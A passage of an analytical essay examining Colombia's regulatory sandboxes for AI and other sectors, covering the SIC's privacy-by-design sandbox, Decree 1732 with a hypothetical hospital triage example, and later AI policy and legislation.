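Much of the better evidence concerns money. In 2021, Guío Español cited a study by the South Korean researchers Goo and Heo, which found that venture investment in financial technology had grown in nine places with sandboxes. In the United Kingdom, 30 percent of the ventures that completed the sandbox received venture investment. But regulators choose promising companies, which attract investors anyway. Guío Español also cites a 2024 paper by Cornelli and colleagues, which found that companies raised 15 percent more capital after entering the British sandbox and were 50 percent more likely to obtain funding. However, a 2022 study of British digital banks did not establish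 that the sandbox had helped them grow, and suggested that it had hurt their financial results.

Even the favourable findings show only that sandboxes help companies, not that they lead to good rules, since weak rules may also attract investors.

There is less evidence on how sandboxes affect the rules themselves, and it is mixed. According to Guio, a review found that health sandboxes had led to changes in processes and policies, while researchers saw no regulatory exemptions result from energy sandboxes. The financial authorities in Kenya and Malaysia credit their sandboxes with encouraging reform. France's data protection authority published general results from its sandbox rounds on digital health in 2021 and education technology in 2022, but Camacho Gutiérrez found no impact studies by the authority. She also reports that, according to several scholars, sandboxes are hard to compare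 because each regulator designs its own so closely around its needs.

A rule changed after a sandbox trial is not necessarily better than the old one. To show an improvement, a researcher would have to follow the new rule after the trial and find out whether it protected people better, or equally well at a lower cost. Comparing it with rules that similar regulators had changed after an ordinary consultation would also help. Guío reports no study of this kind. He says there are not yet enough data to understand the effects of sandboxes in low- and middle-income countries, and leaves open whether they are worth their cost.

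## What Colombian regulators and lawmakers did with the model

The SIC was the first agency to make documented use of the model. On 4 November 2020, the SIC published a draft plan for a sandbox on AI and personal data, eleven weeks after the presidency had apparently posted Guío's text. Citizens, companies, associations and other authorities replied with 17 submissions containing 77 comments, which the SIC answered in February 2021. It published the final text, *Sandbox on privacy by design and by default in Artificial Intelligence projects* (2021), that April. The presidential office that issued the model supplied technical guidance, but the SIC alone was responsible for running the sandbox.

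The SIC named Guío in the final text and quoted a passage from his model. In it, he argued that many agencies could learn at once from one sandbox spanning several sectors, and that this could help the state avoid contradictory rules for each sector. On that basis, the SIC planned to invite other public bodies and companies to take part in its projects or observe them.

### Advice on products that did not exist yet

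"Privacy by design" means building protection for personal data into a product from the start, and "privacy by default" means the product uses as little of that data as possible unless the user chooses otherwise. The sandbox was for AI projects in online commerce, advertising or marketing that would use personal data but had not yet started to. Starting in July 2021, the SIC would advise each participant for free for at least a year on matters such as how to assess a project's privacy risks. Its advice was not binding, and participants had to obey data protection law throughout.

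This does not meet the 2020 model's definition, which, as quoted by Camacho Gutiérrez, follows the British one. The closest thing to relief was a promise that the SIC would consider whether a participant had met accountability standards if it later investigated the company. But a 2013 decree already required the SIC to consider a company's data protection measures when deciding on sanctions, whether or not the company had been in a sandbox.

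The SIC did have a legal question, which was whether to add privacy by design to Colombia's 2012 data protection statute, which does not mention it. In an entry for an international award, the SIC (2021) described the sandbox as a tool to "verify in practice the importance" of adding it, which rather assumes that the addition is important. The sandbox was also poorly suited to answering the question because it covered only the design stage. Officials could learn whether willing engineers were able to plan for privacy, but not whether anyone's data ended up safer as a result. An advantage of this restriction was that no customer was exposed to an untested product.

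### Three projects, no published results

Camacho Gutiérrez found three projects that entered the sandbox:

- In 2021, the SIC admitted Evolución Index Core, a digital microcredit project in which the company NaaS Colombia wanted to use AI to build a new credit model.
- In the same year, it admitted a chatbot from the Barranquilla mayor's office, meant to answer citizens' enquiries and promote the city's events and programmes.
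- In 2022, it admitted "diyosoy", a system from Wolman Group de Colombia for reducing online impersonation by drawing inferences from public personal data.

Camacho Gutiérrez found no record of any project admitted in 2023. By the time she finished collecting data that December, the SIC had not published results or lessons from either round. The SIC had also set the terms of participants' liability for harm in private written agreements, which the public could not see. She concluded that the SIC seemed to have abandoned the sandbox, and wondered whether it could sustain such a policy when its leadership changed.

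The sandbox's reputation was much better than its record. According to the SIC's *Newsletter July* (2021), it was nominated for an innovation award from the Global Privacy Assembly, the international association of data protection authorities. Voting closed on 13 August 2021, when the first round had barely begun. Camacho Gutiérrez notes that the concept papers for sandboxes in Brazil and Chile both cite Colombia as a success. The Chilean paper is by Guío and dates from August 2021, the same month Camacho Gutiérrez gives for the Colombian sandbox's launch, so he could not have been relying on results.

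Guío was more critical of the sandbox in his later ECLAC report, where he writes that it experimented little with rules because the SIC mainly wanted to try the method for the first time. Lawyers led the team, so discussions centred on the applicable law rather than the technology. He thinks the sandbox had limited impact because privacy by design was not an urgent question for Colombian regulators, or at least nobody had properly connected it to a planned reform. The first participants took two years to produce initial results.

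In the same report, Guio defines a regulatory sandbox as a platform where the authority temporarily relaxes certain rules to learn from the outcome. He adds that a sandbox that doesn't relax any rules is closer to a place for legal advice. The first sandbox to draw on his model was not a regulatory sandbox by that definition.

Guio says the SIC hoped to write guidelines based on what it learned from the sandbox, and in August 2024 it issued instructions on AI and personal data. In them, the SIC calls privacy by design a proactive way of meeting the duty of accountability, in nearly the same words as in its earlier sandbox text. The SIC had already attributed the idea in that text to guidelines that it and other Ibero-American authorities published in 2019, so the similar wording does not show that officials learned anything from the three projects.

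### Decree 1732

The decree of December 2021 went further than the SIC had, because it allowed agencies to grant exemptions. Congress had ordered the decree a year earlier in Law 2069, a statute to promote entrepreneurship. The law gave the government twelve months to write rules allowing every ministry to create a sandbox. Camacho Gutiérrez reports that the law's supporters wanted to extend sandboxes beyond finance.

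The Ministerio de Comercio, Industria y Turismo acknowledged that it built the decree on the 2020 model. This is strong evidence that the model influenced the decree as a whole, but it does not show that any particular provision came from Guío, and some provisions have another documented origin.

The duty to publish selection criteria, for example, looks like the model's principle of merit-based and transparent selection. But the ministry says it changed the draft after the SIC, acting as competition authority, warned in November 2021 that agencies might design their calls to favour particular companies. The decree's technical committee also resembles Guío's Mesa Sandbox, but Congress had already required such a committee in the law. The ministry placed the committee inside the National Competitiveness and Innovation System, where Guío had reported that the Mesa might go, so the model may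 have influenced its location.

The committee can pass companies' proposals to the right agency, give advice, coordinate sandboxes that involve several regulators and recommend reforms. It cannot make an agency open a sandbox, and an agency that rejects a company's proposal only has to give reasons.

The decree leaves out the beach almost entirely. The word appears only in the preamble, as part of the model's title, and the decree does not define a beach or set a procedure for opening one. An agency could create something similar by setting no maximum number of participants, since the cap is optional, but it would have to finish within two years. The committee may also propose other "exploratory mechanisms", a category broad enough to include a beach.

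### A hospital tries to use the decree

Suppose a company in Medellín has developed an AI tool that sorts patients arriving at an emergency department into five levels of urgency. A health ministry resolution, also invented, requires a nurse or doctor to assign every level. The company wants its tool to assign the two least urgent levels without anyone's approval. Under the decree, the process would go roughly like this:

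1. The company sends its idea to the technical committee, which forwards it to the health ministry. If the ministry agrees, its lawyers, economists and technical specialists write a sandbox project. They name the rule they will relax, their legal authority to do so, the length of the trial, the number of participants and the selection criteria. The agency that supervises hospitals must take part.
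2. The ministry publishes the project for 15 calendar days of consultation. A nurses' union might object that nurses notice things the tool does not measure, such as a patient's fear of the man who brought her in. The ministry has to consider the comment but does not have to accept it.
3. The ministry opens a call for at least 30 calendar days. Competitors can apply too, and small companies face lighter requirements. Once it has chosen the participants, it publishes their names for at least 15 days so that people whose existing rights are affected can object.
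4. Each participant receives a temporary operating certificate. It lists the relaxed rule, the permitted activities, the measures of success and the insurance or other guarantees against harm. One useful measure here would be how often a doctor later moves a patient to a more urgent level.
5. The trial runs for up to 12 months, and the ministry can renew it once for up to 12 more. Patients must give explicit consent beforehand, after hearing about the risks, and can withdraw at any time. The company is liable for harm to them and to third parties, and its advertising must state that the tool operates under a temporary exemption. The supervisor keeps all its powers.
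6. Before the trial ends, the ministry and the participants report on how well the exemption worked. The ministry then writes a plan for improving the rules, in which it considers making the exemption permanent.

The procedure is fairly careful. The decree's rules on consent and compensation protect customers much better than Guío's later RESMA test does. The advertising rule also makes it harder for a company to present admission to the sandbox as official approval.

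But an unconscious or confused patient in an emergency department cannot consent, so a nurse would have to triage her as usual. The trial would leave out many of the people for whom a mistake is most dangerous. Even if the tool performed well on everyone else, the ministry would not know whether it could recognise a confused patient with a serious illness.

The last step is the weakest. Participants help evaluate an exemption they would probably like to keep. The ministry must send the report to the technical committee, but the decree does not require anyone to publish it, though Law 2069 requires the committee to promote public access to information about sandboxes. The ministry must also write a plan, but it has no obligation to change a rule and no deadline for doing so.

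### Where the decree would stop the hospital

An agency cannot use the decree to relax rules that rank above its own, rules outside its powers, directly applicable supranational rules, or the substance of labour and tax obligations. It also cannot grant exceptions to fundamental rights or the procedures that protect them. The health ministry could therefore lift its own resolution but not a statute. It also could not let the hospital ignore its nurses' labour rights on the grounds that the tool had taken over part of their work.

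Even lifting the resolution might be unlawful. The ministry would have to argue that a nurse's assessment is only one way of getting patients the care they are entitled to. A patient whose heart attack was misjudged and who waited six hours could reply that assessment by a qualified person is part of her right to health, and a judge might agree.

The decree also excludes initiatives related to personal data protection and telecommunications, and innovations in activities supervised by the Superintendencia Financiera de Colombia (SFC), the financial supervisor. These have their own rules. The data protection exclusion matters most here, because the tool cannot sort patients without their health data.

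Under the narrower and more plausible reading of the exclusion, the ministry could relax the rule about nurses, but data protection law would still apply in full. Each certificate has to include requirements for complying with that law, which would be pointless if no project using personal data could enter. A broad reading would keep out the hospital tool and almost any other AI product that makes decisions about people.

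But if the company also wanted to retrain its tool on old patient records without asking the patients, the health ministry could not allow it. The SIC's sandbox would not help either, since it offered no exemptions and accepted only projects in commerce, advertising and marketing. The company would need permission from the telecommunications authorities to test a new way of sending readings from ambulances by radio, and from the SFC to sell health insurance priced according to the tool's scores. One product could require three or four separate permissions, although the passage the SIC quoted from the model was an argument for a single sandbox across sectors.

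Camacho Gutiérrez asks how Colombian authorities will decide whether an AI sandbox belongs to the SIC, and why a company would choose the SIC's scheme if another agency could offer exemptions.

There is no good evidence that any agency has had to answer them. Her list of Latin American AI sandboxes as of May 2024 includes only one from Colombia, the SIC's, which opened before the decree and is outside it. She says sandboxes under the decree might appear in future. Guío's report covers two Colombian sandboxes, run by the SIC and the SFC, and neither depends on the decree. Probably no agency had used the decree for AI by May 2024, though one may have opened a sandbox for something else.

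### Finance and telecommunications

Guio dates Colombia's most established sandbox, the SFC's, to 2017, three years before he wrote the 2020 model, so it was not based on his proposal. The government later gave the sandbox a fuller legal framework in *Decreto 1234 de 2020*. According to Guio, its unit has no more than four or five people, who also do other work.

The entry conditions for the SFC's sandbox were almost the reverse of the SIC's. For a 2022 competition, the SFC (2022) wanted products that were nearly ready for the market but that existing rules barred companies from using outside the sandbox. The winners would receive technical and legal advice, with support from the Inter-American Development Bank, to help them obtain a temporary certificate. Unlike an SIC trial, an SFC trial could therefore show what happened when a company did something the rules normally forbade.

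CriptoNoticias, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the SFC closed its cryptocurrency pilot, which began in 2021, after about three years and released some of the findings. The site expected them to help shape a regulatory framework, while the SFC repeated its warnings about the risks of cryptocurrencies. Even this better-designed trial had not yet led to a rule when it closed.

In telecommunications, the CRC had set up its sandbox before the model appeared. The technology ministry added another framework through MinTIC's *Decreto 1448 de 2022* (2022), issued in August, four days before President Duque left office. His successor's government used it. In MinTIC's *Gobierno nacional inicia Sandbox Regulatorio para obligaciones de hacer* (2022), published that November, the ministry invited mobile operators to working sessions on proposals for a sandbox about paying for radio spectrum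 with projects instead of money. This had little to do with AI, but it shows that regulatory sandboxes survived a change of government.

### The 2025 policy and Bill 043

In its AI roadmap of February 2024, the science ministry also reaffirmed the importance of setting up regulatory sandboxes, according to Camacho Gutiérrez. A year later, the government approved a new national AI policy, CONPES 4144. It presents AI as a way to improve food security, reduce poverty and build a knowledge economy, and takes the 2019 policy as a point of reference (CONPES, 2025).

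That reference shows a link to CONPES 3975, the 2019 policy, but not to Guío's model. The policy had called for sandboxes before Guío wrote his model, so later officials could have taken the idea directly from the policy.

Colombian lawmakers could also have found the idea of AI sandboxes in several other sources. Colombia adheres to the OECD's AI principles, which recommend that governments consider controlled environments for testing AI. The EU included sandboxes in its AI Act, and Camacho Gutiérrez found them in draft AI laws or regulations in Brazil, Chile and Peru. The model may have reached lawmakers indirectly through CAF, which supported concept papers for AI sandboxes in Colombia, Chile and Brazil, but CAF's involvement does not show who influenced a particular Colombian clause.

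The same caution applies to the government's attempt to pass a general AI law. The science ministry (Minciencias) draft, *Por medio del cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, is dated 7 May 2025, and its title refers to "ethical and responsible" development. Bill 043 of 2025 in the Senate (Bill 324 in the House) had almost the same title but added "competitive and innovative", words that would also have suited the 2019 policy. The bill's title is quoted in *Intervención ciudadana colectiva*, a submission to Congress by the academic-led Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor sobre Regulación de Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia.

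Bill 043 included articles on sandboxes, but it failed in Congress. This mattered because a statute could have allowed regulators to experiment with the requirements of other statutes, which Decree 1732 cannot do. Congress could also have settled whether the SIC or another agency should run trials in which AI systems use personal data. Both the bill and Guío's proposal chose sandboxes, but this is weak evidence of his influence because so many other governments had also chosen them.

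The government that took office in August 2026 inherited a general decree on sandboxes, but not the AI statute its predecessor had wanted. It is uncertain whether the new government will use the decree for AI. Meanwhile, legislators were addressing AI through narrower subjects. In July 2026, Centro Democrático, the party of former president Duque, prepared a bill on AI at work, *Armonización de la Inteligencia Artificial para el Trabajo* (2026), which lists the 2019 policy among its legal foundations.
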